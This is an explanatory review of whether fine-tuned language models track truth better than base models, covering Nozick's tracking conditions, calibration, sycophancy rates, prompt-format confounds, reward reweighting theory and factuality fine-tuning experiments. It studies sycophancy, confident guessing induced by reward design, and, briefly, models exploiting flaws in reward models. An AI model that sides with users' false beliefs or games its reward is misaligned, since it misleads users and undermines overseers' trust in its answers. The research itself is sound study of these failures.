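# Do fine-tuned language models track truth better than base models? What their failures show

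## What it means for a language model to track the truth

A base language model is trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A fine-tuned model ("tuned" for short) is a base model after further training, which may teach it to follow instructions, write replies that people rate highly, or state fewer falsehoods. The chatbots in public use are fine-tuned models. The further training changes how a model answers factual questions, and researchers have tried to establish whether it makes the answers match the facts more closely or mainly changes how the model goes wrong. A tuned model can guess, decline to answer, state a falsehood confidently, switch to a user's mistaken answer, or change its answer when the question is reworded.

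Accuracy, the share of questions that a model gets right, is not enough to show whether the model tracks the truth. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time. One model's confidence drops when it is wrong, so a user can check the doubtful answers, while the other model's errors look just like its correct answers. Accuracy also doesn't show why an answer was right. Suppose a user writes that the capital of Australia is surely Canberra, and the model agrees. The reply is correct, but if the model would have agreed just as readily had the user said Sydney, the reply did not depend on the facts about Australia.

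### Nozick's tracking conditions

Philosophers met the same problem in the theory of knowledge, where a belief can be true by luck. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged reprint from his book *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), starts from a person S who believes a true claim p. For S to know that p, he adds two conditions, which later philosophers call sensitivity and adherence:

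- Sensitivity: if p were not true, S would not believe p.
- Adherence: if p were true, S would believe p.

Nozick explains both conditions with close possible worlds, meaning situations that differ only slightly from the actual one. Sensitivity concerns the nearest situations in which p is false. Adherence concerns nearby situations in which p is still true but something else has changed, so it requires more than p being true and S believing it. When both conditions hold, the belief "tracks the truth".

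Two of Nozick's cases illustrate these conditions. In one, Nozick has good evidence that a colleague in his office owns a Ford. The colleague no longer does, but a stranger in the room happens to own one, so the belief "someone in my office owns a Ford" is true. Nozick would still have believed it if nobody there had owned a Ford, so the belief fails sensitivity. In the other case, newspapers report that a dictator has been killed and then falsely deny it. One person misses the denials and goes on believing the truth. He would have believed the denials if he had read them, so his belief fails adherence. A language model that answers correctly until a user tells it that it is wrong fails in a similar way.

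Nozick later had to amend the conditions because of a case that Barrington retells in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well, but if he had been ill, the family would have kept him at home and told her he was well. She would have believed he was well either way, yet she clearly knows that he is. Nozick's solution was to compare only situations in which she uses the same method, here looking at the boy. Barrington objects that Nozick offers no principled way to decide what counts as the same method. Anyone who tests a language model must similarly decide whether a question asked alone and the same question asked after a user states an opinion count as the same method.

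Other objections concern tracking as a definition of knowledge. Barrington is certain that Socrates, when his jailers gave him the hemlock, was not thinking about the new PlayStation. In the absurdly remote situation where Socrates was thinking about it, Barrington would still believe he was not, so a very well supported belief fails sensitivity. Wolff (1998), in *Nozick, Robert (1938–2002)*, reports another oddity, which many philosophers regard as fatal, that on Nozick's account a person can know "p and q" without knowing q. Neither objection much weakens tracking as a way to test models, because a tester need not decide whether a model knows anything. But the Socrates case does show that failing to respond to a far-fetched change of fact is weak evidence of unreliability.

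### From conditions to tests

A language model tracks the truth if its answers vary with the facts and not with things that have no bearing on the facts. To test sensitivity, a researcher changes the fact and checks whether the answer changes. To test adherence, the researcher leaves the fact alone, changes something irrelevant, such as the user's stated opinion or the wording of the question, and checks whether the answer stays the same.

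The adherence test is cheap, since a researcher can put almost any question in several wordings or add an opinion to it. The sensitivity test is much harder. Nobody can move the capital of Australia to see what a model makes of it, and even if the government did move it, a model whose training had ended would go on answering Canberra. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, states the limit in general form: once developers have fixed the training, a discrepancy that arises afterwards has no path to the model's output. The model's link to the facts is an inherited one. People measured, checked and corrected things and wrote down the results, and where the effects of those corrections survive training, the answers depend on the facts indirectly. A search tool or a fresh document in the prompt adds a live link for the questions it covers. (Reynolds also uses the word "truth-tracking",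 but for the general pattern of support that helps a system get things right, and not for Nozick's conditions on knowledge.)

Researchers therefore use indirect tests. They can ask about many different facts and see whether the answers differ where the facts do. They can place an altered document in the prompt, although this mostly tests how the model reads. They can also alter the model, as in *Believe It or Not* (2025), which examines how deeply models believe facts that researchers have implanted in them. In one of its measures, researchers give a second model descriptions of two phenomena, tell it which one is false, and ask it which one a reply fits. All these methods vary the text that reaches the model without changing the world. They can show that a model's answers follow the written record, but a model that repeats a widespread error in that record will still pass.

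### What each stage of training rewards

Developers build a fine-tuned model in stages. In pretraining, they use a vast collection of text to adjust the model's weights, its internal numbers, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. The result is the base model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they continue training on example prompts with answers to imitate. Preference training then pushes the model towards replies that raters prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, the reward model, usually learns to predict the raters' choices and scores the replies. In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers train on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. Many developers add reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, where a program scores the output, for example by running tests on code or comparing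 a result with a known answer.

These stages train the model toward different targets. Reynolds points out that rater approval is a fact about people, and that a model can track this fact very accurately while its statements about everything else get worse. His clearest case is sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. A checker corrects the model against a target that does not depend on anyone's approval, but only on the matters it covers and only during training. A model that learned arithmetic with a checker still has no way to tell whether a figure it gives today is right.

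Some fine-tuning aims directly at factuality. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. R-Tuning teaches a model to express uncertainty, using training examples built around the boundary of what it appears to know. TruthRL gives separate rewards for correct answers, errors and abstentions (replies that decline to answer or say "I don't know"). General instruction and preference training has wider aims, such as helpfulness and following a requested format, and any effect on truthfulness may be a by-product.

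Most comparisons of base and tuned models test general fine-tuning. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026), for instance, uses "instruction-tuned" to mean the end point of whatever process the vendor used. Of the six model families in that experiment, only OLMo2 came with base, SFT, DPO and final versions at matched sizes. A finding about "instruction tuning" is therefore usually about a mixture of methods, and it does not show what training aimed at the truth would do.

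### The parts of a failure profile

A failure profile records how a model fails, not just how often. The simplest part is how many questions the model gets right, gets wrong and declines to answer. Terven and colleagues summarize this split with coverage, the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Neither measure is enough alone, since a model can avoid every error by never answering. Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions. Model A answers them all, getting 60 right and 40 wrong, while model B gets 55 right and 10 wrong, and declines 35. A has the higher accuracy, but its selective risk is 40%, against about 15% for B. Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does compared with an abstention, and the scoring rule has to specify that.

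Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy: among answers held at 70% confidence, 70% should be right. It differs from accuracy, and it also differs from the ability to tell good answers from bad ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model which always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, although its confidence gives no hint as to which answers are wrong. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

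ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

The result depends on where the confidence figure comes from. It may be the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, a number the model states in words, or something a reader infers from hedging and refusals. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that these signals are not interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on another. They also reviewed the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results, though they present the review as an illustration, not a full survey.

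An average such as ECE can still hide confident errors, which matter most. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts answers by whether they are correct and by whether the geometric mean of the model's token probabilities reaches 0.95. Using the geometric mean keeps long answers from looking uncertain merely because they are long. A system that sends low-confidence answers to a human reviewer will catch an error made with 0.35 confidence but miss one made with 0.95, even though both count the same in an error rate.

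The profile also includes flips, in which the model prefers the correct answer to a plain question but switches to a false one when someone suggests it. De Marez and colleagues treat a flip as depending on how strongly the model favoured the truth beforehand and how far the pressure moves it. Prompt stability measures how little the answers change when a researcher rewords a question without changing its meaning. Researchers need to measure accuracy as well, because a model that gives the same false answer to every wording is perfectly stable.

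Finally, it matters whether a model's errors are on hard or easy questions. Users can learn to be careful with obscure topics, but errors on easy questions are harder to guard against. Researchers measure difficulty in different ways. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) gave each question to three models and counted how many got it right, from none (hardest) to three (easiest). Huang and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to separate well-known subjects from obscure ones. The two measures can disagree, since a question about a famous subject can be difficult, and the three models may share gaps that affect the count.

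### Why resistance needs a test in both directions

A model that never changes its answer would have a flip rate of zero but would also reject every valid correction, so a low flip rate alone doesn't show that a model tracks the truth. To account for this, Seo and colleagues asked 14 models 42,608 factual questions, presenting each question alone, with a correct opinion from the user, and with an incorrect one. They then classified every change of answer by whether the model's first answer was right and whether the user's opinion was right.

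| Model's answer to the plain question | User's suggestion | Model's answer after the suggestion | Name of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Sycophancy rate |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correction rate |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Regression rate |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Self-correction rate |

Each rate is a share of the questions with the same first answer and the same kind of suggestion. Both rates are 0% for a model that never changes its answer and 100% for one that always repeats the user's suggestion. Tracking the truth requires a low sycophancy rate and a high correction rate, which a model can achieve only if it has some information of its own to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

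In the experiment, larger models gave up correct answers less often. Seo and colleagues conclude that larger models resist better but recover no better from their own errors. The evidence for the second claim is mixed. The self-correction rate showed no consistent trend with size, but the correction rate tended to rise with size in most model families, with Mistral the exception. All 14 models were instruction-tuned, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of tuning. De Marez and colleagues compare base and tuned versions, but they keep only questions on which the model initially favoured the true answer. That is the right choice for studying resistance, but it means that their flip rates don't measure openness to correction.

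### The prompt-format problem

Base and tuned models are difficult to compare in practice because they handle prompts differently. A tuned model is trained to respond to prompts in a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. A base model has not learned to treat this layout as a request. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. On a factual test, such output would look like total ignorance.

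Prompt format can even determine whether the base or tuned version of a model scores higher. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) compares the two on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. With few-shot prompting, where the prompt includes solved examples before the question, the tuned models did better. Without examples, the tuned version of LLaMA3-70B scored 32.7% below its base version. The two versions' answers were also sampled by different methods, so prompt format is not the only possible explanation, but the reversal is hard to attribute to a difference in mathematical knowledge.

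Giving both versions the same plain prompt does not make the comparison fair either. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) did this on purpose, but acknowledged that it could put the tuned models at a disadvantage because they had learned to answer questions rather than complete sentences. A follow-up tested 21 tuned models, each with its own template.

Few-shot prompting is a partial remedy, because a base model can continue a pattern in its prompt. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), three worked examples raised the accuracy of the base model Gemma-2-9B by 20 to 54 percentage points, which closed much of the gap to its tuned version. But the base model still wrote its reasoning in the required numbered steps at most 22% of the time. Examples can therefore bring out ability that a question alone does not, even if the base model's replies still differ in format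 from the tuned model's.

A stronger control is to test both models in both formats. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) tests the base and tuned versions with and without the chat template, and repeats the comparison with 14 other prompt formulations. A gap between the models that appears in every format is unlikely to come from the template. Huang and colleagues ran a smaller version of this control, testing a base model with examples, the tuned model with its template, and the tuned model with the base model's prompt. Removing the template reduced confident errors in all three model pairs, but the tuned models still made at least four times as many as their base versions. The paper's tables disagree on the exact counts, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

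Researchers can also compare the probabilities that a model gives to different answers, instead of using free-form replies. De Marez and colleagues do this with two-option questions, and average over both orders of the options so that a preference for "A" or "B" cancels out. Format still affects the results. In *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026), adding the chat template made the measured margins of two tuned Qwen2.5 models much larger, though the tuned models stayed ahead of the base ones at every size.

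What researchers score affects how much a probability score depends on the model's skill at the task. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) turned each option of a multiple-choice question into a complete statement and checked whether the model gave the true statement the highest probability. Across 95 base and tuned models, accuracy on this measure rose slowly with size, and tuning made little difference to it. Accuracy on ordinary prompted questions rose steeply with size, and it overtook statement accuracy at smaller sizes in tuned models than in base models. When the researchers instead scored the options within the original question, the results resembled those from prompting.

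Bondielli and colleagues infer that instruction tuning mainly improves a model's ability to turn its existing preferences into an answer in the requested form. If they are right, part of the apparent factual gain from tuning comes from better answering technique. Their measure alone is too rough to establish this, because the probability of a statement depends on its phrasing as well as its truth. For most of the models, the two most probable statements had nearly equal probabilities, so a small difference in wording could determine which ranked higher.

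## Theory: how pretraining and reward training shape a model's errors

Pretraining and reward training optimize a model for different targets, so they should produce different errors. In pretraining, developers minimize the cross-entropy loss, which for each token of real text is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The loss is high when that probability is low, whether the model put most of its probability on another token or spread it over many. In reward training, developers raise the average score of the model's replies. If the score counts only correct answers, a confident error gets the same score as a hesitant one.

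### Why a base model's confidence tends to match its accuracy

Confidence in a written answer is hard to define, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer in different tokens. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sample many replies to each question, reduce each to a short answer, and group answers with the same meaning into one class. The semantic confidence is the share of replies in the largest class, so if 35 of 50 replies amount to "Paris", it is 70%. The model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often the largest class is correct.

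Nothing in pretraining explicitly optimizes for this. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple explain it with a three-step argument but prove only the first step in full.

The first step connects calibration to the training loss. Suppose a model has 70% semantic confidence on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. A simple rule would improve it: whenever the confidence is 70%, move probability away from the largest class until it is 60%. The part of the loss that depends on the class then falls:

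before: −(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696

after: −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) ≈ 0.673

In general, such a rule multiplies the probability of every reply in the largest class by exp(τ), where τ depends only on the confidence, and then rescales all the probabilities so they add up to 1. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such rule lowers its loss. They also prove an approximate version for nearly calibrated models.

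The second step is the assumption that a well-trained base model has no easy improvements left, because training would already have made them. Earlier work proved a weaker claim of this type for somewhat larger models trained to the lowest loss, but nobody has proved the assumption for real language models.

The third step identifies which improvements are easy to make. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it has to adjust the probabilities for its first token. This requires an estimate, before the reply begins, of how likely the model is to answer "Paris" in any wording. It doesn't require information about whether Paris is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the model has such estimates throughout its reply, a small additional computation is enough to make the adjustment. They do not prove that training finds this computation.

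If the argument is right, base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. They may lose calibration when they reason step by step, because a model often cannot predict its final answer before reasoning. The argument gives no reason to expect calibration after reward training, because that training no longer minimizes the prediction loss.

### Tests on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with about 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. (Their text calls Google's models "Gemini", but the list of models names the open Gemma versions.) They used four datasets:

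- GSM8K, school-level math;
- OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly competition-level math;
- TriviaQA, general trivia;
- SimpleQA, factual questions that its makers chose because GPT models found them hard.

Every prompt used five worked examples to elicit a word or phrase, a full sentence or, on the math datasets only, step-by-step reasoning. The researchers sampled 50 replies per question and measured calibration with a smoothed version of expected calibration error.

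Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. Models with under a billion parameters were calibrated about as well as large ones, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. A small base model can therefore get most trivia questions wrong and still give each answer in proportion to that answer's chance of being right.

As predicted, reasoning step by step removed this match on the math datasets, and the base models became underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was nearly always correct, but it often appeared in only a modest share of the 50 replies.

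A further experiment tested the proposed mechanism more directly, using Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes. The researchers trained a small add-on for each model to produce, straight from the question, the spread of final answers the base model would give. The base model was well calibrated where the add-on learned this easily. The largest failures occurred with step-by-step reasoning and when the smallest model answered in sentences. This is a correlation over 15 cases on one dataset, but it fits the third step of the argument well.

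### Why a calibrated base model must still err

A calibrated model still makes errors, since it is wrong 40% of the time when it is 60% confident. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a minimum rate at which a base model produces plausible falsehoods, even if its training text contains no errors.

Their proof turns the model into a judge of statements. Take a set of plausible statements, of which V is the valid part and E the errors. Count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as "error" otherwise. Then test this judge on an equal mix of real training text and random errors. If it misclassifies a share m of the test, the share of errors in the model's own output has a lower limit:

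error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The second term is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, where 364 dates are wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at one threshold. The model gives some statements a probability above 1/|E|, and δ is the gap between how often the model outputs one of these statements and how often one appears in real text. Pretraining should keep δ small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by rescaling the probabilities of those statements. Nakkiran and colleagues use the same kind of reasoning for semantic confidence.

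The bound is easiest to apply to arbitrary facts, such as the birthdays of strangers, which no pattern in the text reveals. Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of all the others, with only one way to write it. They also assume that the training text contains only correct answers and "I don't know". Let s be the singleton rate, meaning the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number N of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

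error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where w is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

The formula uses singletons because of an estimator devised by Alan Turing. If 20% of the examples in a sample are the only ones of their kind, then about 20% of further examples will be of kinds that the sample missed. On those questions a model can only guess. For birthdays, with 100 million training examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the two middle terms subtract about 2 percentage points, so a model with δ = 0 errs at least 18% of the time. With one million examples they subtract over 12 points, and the bound falls below 8%. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can get close to the singleton rate, so nobody can raise the bound much for large samples.

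A model could avoid these errors by always declining to answer, but its output would then differ from the training text, where people who discuss a birthday usually state it, and δ would be large. "Calibrated" therefore has a narrow meaning in this theorem. A tuned model can avoid the bound by saying "I don't know" in the right places, so the theorem does not imply that every model whose confidence matches its accuracy must state falsehoods.

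The result extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which did not include questions or the option of declining to answer. *Innovation* (2026) restates the conditions of that proof. The strict version assumes that all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true, and a weaker version lets this probability differ from the average by a limited factor. Many real facts do not fit the strict condition. For example, a model that has never read where someone was born can often guess well from the person's name and language.

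Some errors have other causes, and further training can remove some of these. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a version trained to reason, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. The singleton argument doesn't apply here because nothing was missing from DeepSeek-V3's training text.

### What a reward does to the base model's answers

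Developers who train with a reward usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let p_base(y) be the starting probability of reply y, p_new(y) its probability after training, r(y) its reward, and β the weight of the penalty. For one question, training aims to maximize

Σ p_new(y) × [r(y) − β × ln(p_new(y) ÷ p_base(y))]

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one reply to another cannot help. This requires the expression in square brackets to be the same for every reply, which gives

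p_new(y) ∝ p_base(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. A smaller β makes the effect of the reward stronger. If one reply has a reward 0.3 higher than another and β is 0.1, the odds of the first over the second rise by a factor of e³, or about 20. The formula only reweights replies that the base model already produces, so a reply that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

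Nakkiran and colleagues' correction rules have the same exponential form. If a base model is calibrated, none of these rules can lower its prediction loss. Reward training still reweights the answers to increase the reward, so it will generally disturb the calibration.

Consider a group of questions that the model cannot tell apart. The base model answers A 60% of the time, B 30% of the time, and "don't know" the remaining 10%. A is right for 60% of the questions and B for 30%. The model cannot learn which questions to answer with A and which with B, so only the average reward of each reply matters. Let β be 0.1.

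In the first case, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0. The average rewards are 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0 for "don't know". The three weights are 0.6 × e⁶ ≈ 242, 0.3 × e³ ≈ 6 and 0.1, so A has 97.5% of the total.

If a wrong answer now loses 3 points, the average reward of A becomes 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, and that of B becomes 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.8. The weight of A falls to 0.6 × e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.0015 and that of B to almost zero, while "don't know" keeps its weight of 0.1 and makes up 98.5% of the total.

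| Model | Says A | Says B | Says "don't know" | Replies that are right | Replies that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| Trained with 1 for right, 0 otherwise | 97.5% | 2.4% | 0.04% | 59.2% | 40.7% |
| Trained with 1 for right, −3 for wrong, 0 for "don't know" | 1.5% | under 0.01% | 98.5% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

All three models have the same information, but one trained model almost never declines to answer and the other almost always does. The first reward raises accuracy from 45% to 59%, although the model has learned no facts. Taking the base model's most common answer instead of a single sample would have given 60% accuracy without any training. Confidence in A rises from 60% to 97.5%, but A is still right for 60% of the questions.

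A modest change in the scoring can also turn a model that guesses into one that says "don't know". With a penalty of 1.5 for errors, A scores zero on average, the same as "don't know", but the model would still say A about 86% of the time because the base model gave A six times the probability of "don't know". The two replies become equally common at a penalty of about 1.95. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks score answers as the first reward does, and that this encourages developers to train models to guess.

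### Calibration after tuning

Nakkiran and colleagues ran the same tests on instruction-tuned models and found that many were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. On OpenMathInstruct-2, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors of 0.017 to 0.031 when they answered directly. The tuned versions had errors of about 0.5 when they answered in full sentences and about 0.95 when they answered in short phrases.

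An error of 0.95 probably reflects more than overconfidence. A model can only reach it by giving nearly the same answer every time and almost always being wrong, yet these models are good at math. Qwen models sometimes reasoned at length when asked for a short answer, and Nakkiran and colleagues discarded those replies, so a format mismatch may explain part of the figure. The comparison reversed with step-by-step reasoning, which these tuned models are built for. The tuned versions had errors of 0.10 to 0.15, against 0.20 to 0.23 for the base versions.

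To find out which kind of training harms calibration, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version with SFT, and a version with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was markedly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The theory allows for this pattern because SFT still minimizes cross-entropy loss and DPO does not. However, the comparison covers only one lineage at one size. The 2025 version of the paper named reinforcement learning as the cause of miscalibration, but the abstract of the later conference version names "instruction-tuning procedures" in general. The Mistral result better supports the earlier, narrower claim, if DPO is grouped with reinforcement learning.

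Other experiments also suggest that overconfidence comes from what developers reward, and that they can reduce it without giving up preference training. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards produced extremely overconfident models, while SFT gave much better calibration but smaller gains on the task. Changing the reinforcement learning to adjust the probabilities of the decision tokens directly reduced expected calibration error by up to 9 points and preserved accuracy. *CATTO* (2026) reports a similar improvement for preference training. Compared with DPO, its calibration-aware objective lowered the error by about 2 to 8 percentage points on familiar data and about 1 to 10 on unfamiliar data, without a loss of accuracy.

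### How preference training can increase agreement with users

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the same reweighting formula to questions where the user has stated a false belief. (They define β the other way round, so that a larger value means stronger training.) They sort the model's possible replies into those that agree with the user and those that don't, and prove that the share of agreeing replies changes by

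a(1 − a) × (M_agree − M_correct) ÷ Z

Here a is the share of agreeing replies in the base model, M_agree and M_correct are the averages of exp(r/β) over agreeing and correcting replies, and Z is the average over all replies. Weak training shifts the model toward whichever group has the higher average reward. When training is strong, the highest rewards matter more, so a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high rewards can increase sycophancy even if corrections have a higher average reward.

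Because of the factor a(1 − a), training changes a base model little if it almost always or almost never agrees. Suppose every agreeing reply receives 0.2 more reward than every correction and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4. A model that agreed 20% of the time would then agree 65% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time would rise only to 7%. The same reward can do much more harm on questions where the base model was undecided.

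The reward gap comes from the raters' choices. Developers commonly fit the reward model so that the difference between two replies' rewards equals the log-odds that raters prefer one to the other. Shapira and colleagues prove that if this model fits the raters, agreement gets the higher average reward exactly when the log-odds of preferring an agreeing reply to a correcting one are positive on average. Correction can therefore get the higher average reward even when raters favour most of the agreeing replies. For example, suppose ten equally common agreeing replies are each compared with the same correction. If raters prefer nine of them 55% of the time but the tenth only 1% of the time, the average log-odds are about −0.28, and the reward favours correction.

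Raters could favor replies that agree with the user because agreement seems more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes are a worse problem when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, but they do not test this.

To test how often rewards favour agreement, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each factual question that included a mistaken suggestion from the user, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then sampled several replies from a tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more replies, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

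On most prompts, then, the reward pushed the model towards the correct answer. Yet a model trained with reinforcement learning from such feedback was more sycophantic overall than its SFT version. An average can hide this, since small improvements on most prompts may come with large failures on a minority. The measurement is also somewhat artificial, because the researchers told the model to agree or to correct, and its replies might differ without those instructions.

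Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above the base model's level. They have not trained a model with it. The penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so developers need to know which of the user's beliefs are false. A penalty on all agreement would teach the model to reject valid corrections.

### Predictions for failure profiles, and weak points in the theory

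The theory predicts that on plain questions with short answers, a base model's confidence will be close to its accuracy and many of its errors will be on facts that are rare in the training text. A model rewarded only for correct answers should decline to answer less often, vary its answers less, and make more of its errors confidently, even if its accuracy rises. A model penalized for errors should decline much more often. SFT should disturb calibration less than DPO or reinforcement learning. Under pressure from a user, the model should change its answers most on questions where the base model was already uncertain.

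The worked case assumes that the model cannot distinguish between the questions. Suppose instead that an internal signal splits them into two equal groups, and that A is the right answer to 90% of the questions in the first group and 30% in the second. The base model can ignore the signal, give A as its answer 60% of the time in both groups, and still be calibrated on average. Training with a penalty of 3 for each error could then teach the model to answer A in the first group and decline to answer in the second. It would answer 50% of the questions and get 90% of those right. This would improve truth tracking without adding any new facts, because the model's answers would depend on information that it previously left unused.

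The reweighting formula also treats each question separately and assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. But developers adjust one set of weights for all questions, so a model that learns to decline questions about obscure people's birthdays may begin to decline questions about famous people's birthdays too. The formula cannot predict how far this effect spreads. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models learn from limited data and that language models can exploit flaws in the reward models, which could change the predicted effects.

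The argument for calibration strictly applies only to questions that resemble the pretraining text. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. A base model learns from text in which many people repeat the same mistake, so it can repeat that mistake with confidence. Preference training can make the answers to such questions more accurate if the raters know the correct answers.

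## Training experiments: factual accuracy and admitting ignorance

In theory, rewarding only correct answers should teach a model to guess, and penalizing errors should teach it to decline to answer. Researchers have tested both predictions by training models, and have also tried to raise the share of true claims in long replies. Error rates can fall for several reasons, so the most useful results report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. The experiments of 2023 and 2024 began with base models, but most later ones began with instruction-tuned models. Results from instruction-tuned models show what factuality-oriented fine-tuning adds to a tuned model, not how tuned models differ from base models.

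### Teaching a model to prefer its more accurate replies

A long reply such as a biography mixes true and false claims, and professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes to check one biography of a well-known person. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) therefore automated the checking and used the results to train Llama base models with 7 billion parameters.

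In the biography experiment, a base model wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 people. GPT-3.5 split every biography into single claims, such as a person's year of birth, and the researchers gave each claim a truthfulness score. For each person, they compared the ten biographies in all 45 possible pairs and marked the biography with the higher average score in each pair as preferred. They trained the model on its own replies with SFT, then on these pairs with DPO.

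They scored claims in two ways. The first, FActScore, used a small model to check a biography's claims against Wikipedia, and the score was the share that Wikipedia supported. The second used no outside source. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, a base model answered it 20 times, and the score was the share of answers that matched the most common one (in effect, Nakkiran and colleagues' semantic confidence). This score measures only how consistently the base model answers, not whether the claim is true.

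Tian and colleagues tested the trained models on biographies of 59 other people, and ran a parallel experiment with questions about medical conditions. The factuality-tuned model's rate of false claims was 58% lower in biographies and 40% lower in medical answers than that of Llama-2-chat, which Meta had trained from the same kind of base model with general RLHF.

Long replies have no separate category for "I don't know". The nearest equivalent is leaving out a claim, so the counts of true and false claims are more informative than the accuracy rate. The model trained on Wikipedia scores made more true claims and fewer false ones than the SFT-only model on both tasks. No other method in the experiment did both, although training on the model's own consistency came close. However, the researchers used the same checking procedure for training and testing, so the model may have partly learned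 to pass that check.

### Why accurate training text can make a model less accurate

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that replies written with the help of a search system made worse training examples, even though they were more accurate. They had the base model Llama-2 7B write 500 biographies with retrieved documents in its prompt. These biographies contained more true claims than those written without documents (18.6 on average, against 14.4) and fewer false ones (15.9 against 22.0). The researchers then trained the model on the biographies written with documents and tested it without documents on 183 other people and entities.

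| Version of Llama-2 7B | True claims | False claims | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9 |
| SFT on biographies written with documents | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7 |
| DPO on pairs of its own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6 |
| DPO preferring biographies written with documents to its own | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5 |

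In the last row, the model made about 48 claims per biography, compared with 37 after the corresponding SFT, but slightly fewer of them were true. It had learned to write in as much detail as an author with sources, without having the sources. When the researchers instead ranked the model's own biographies, as Tian and colleagues had done, both counts improved on the base model, but only by about one claim each.

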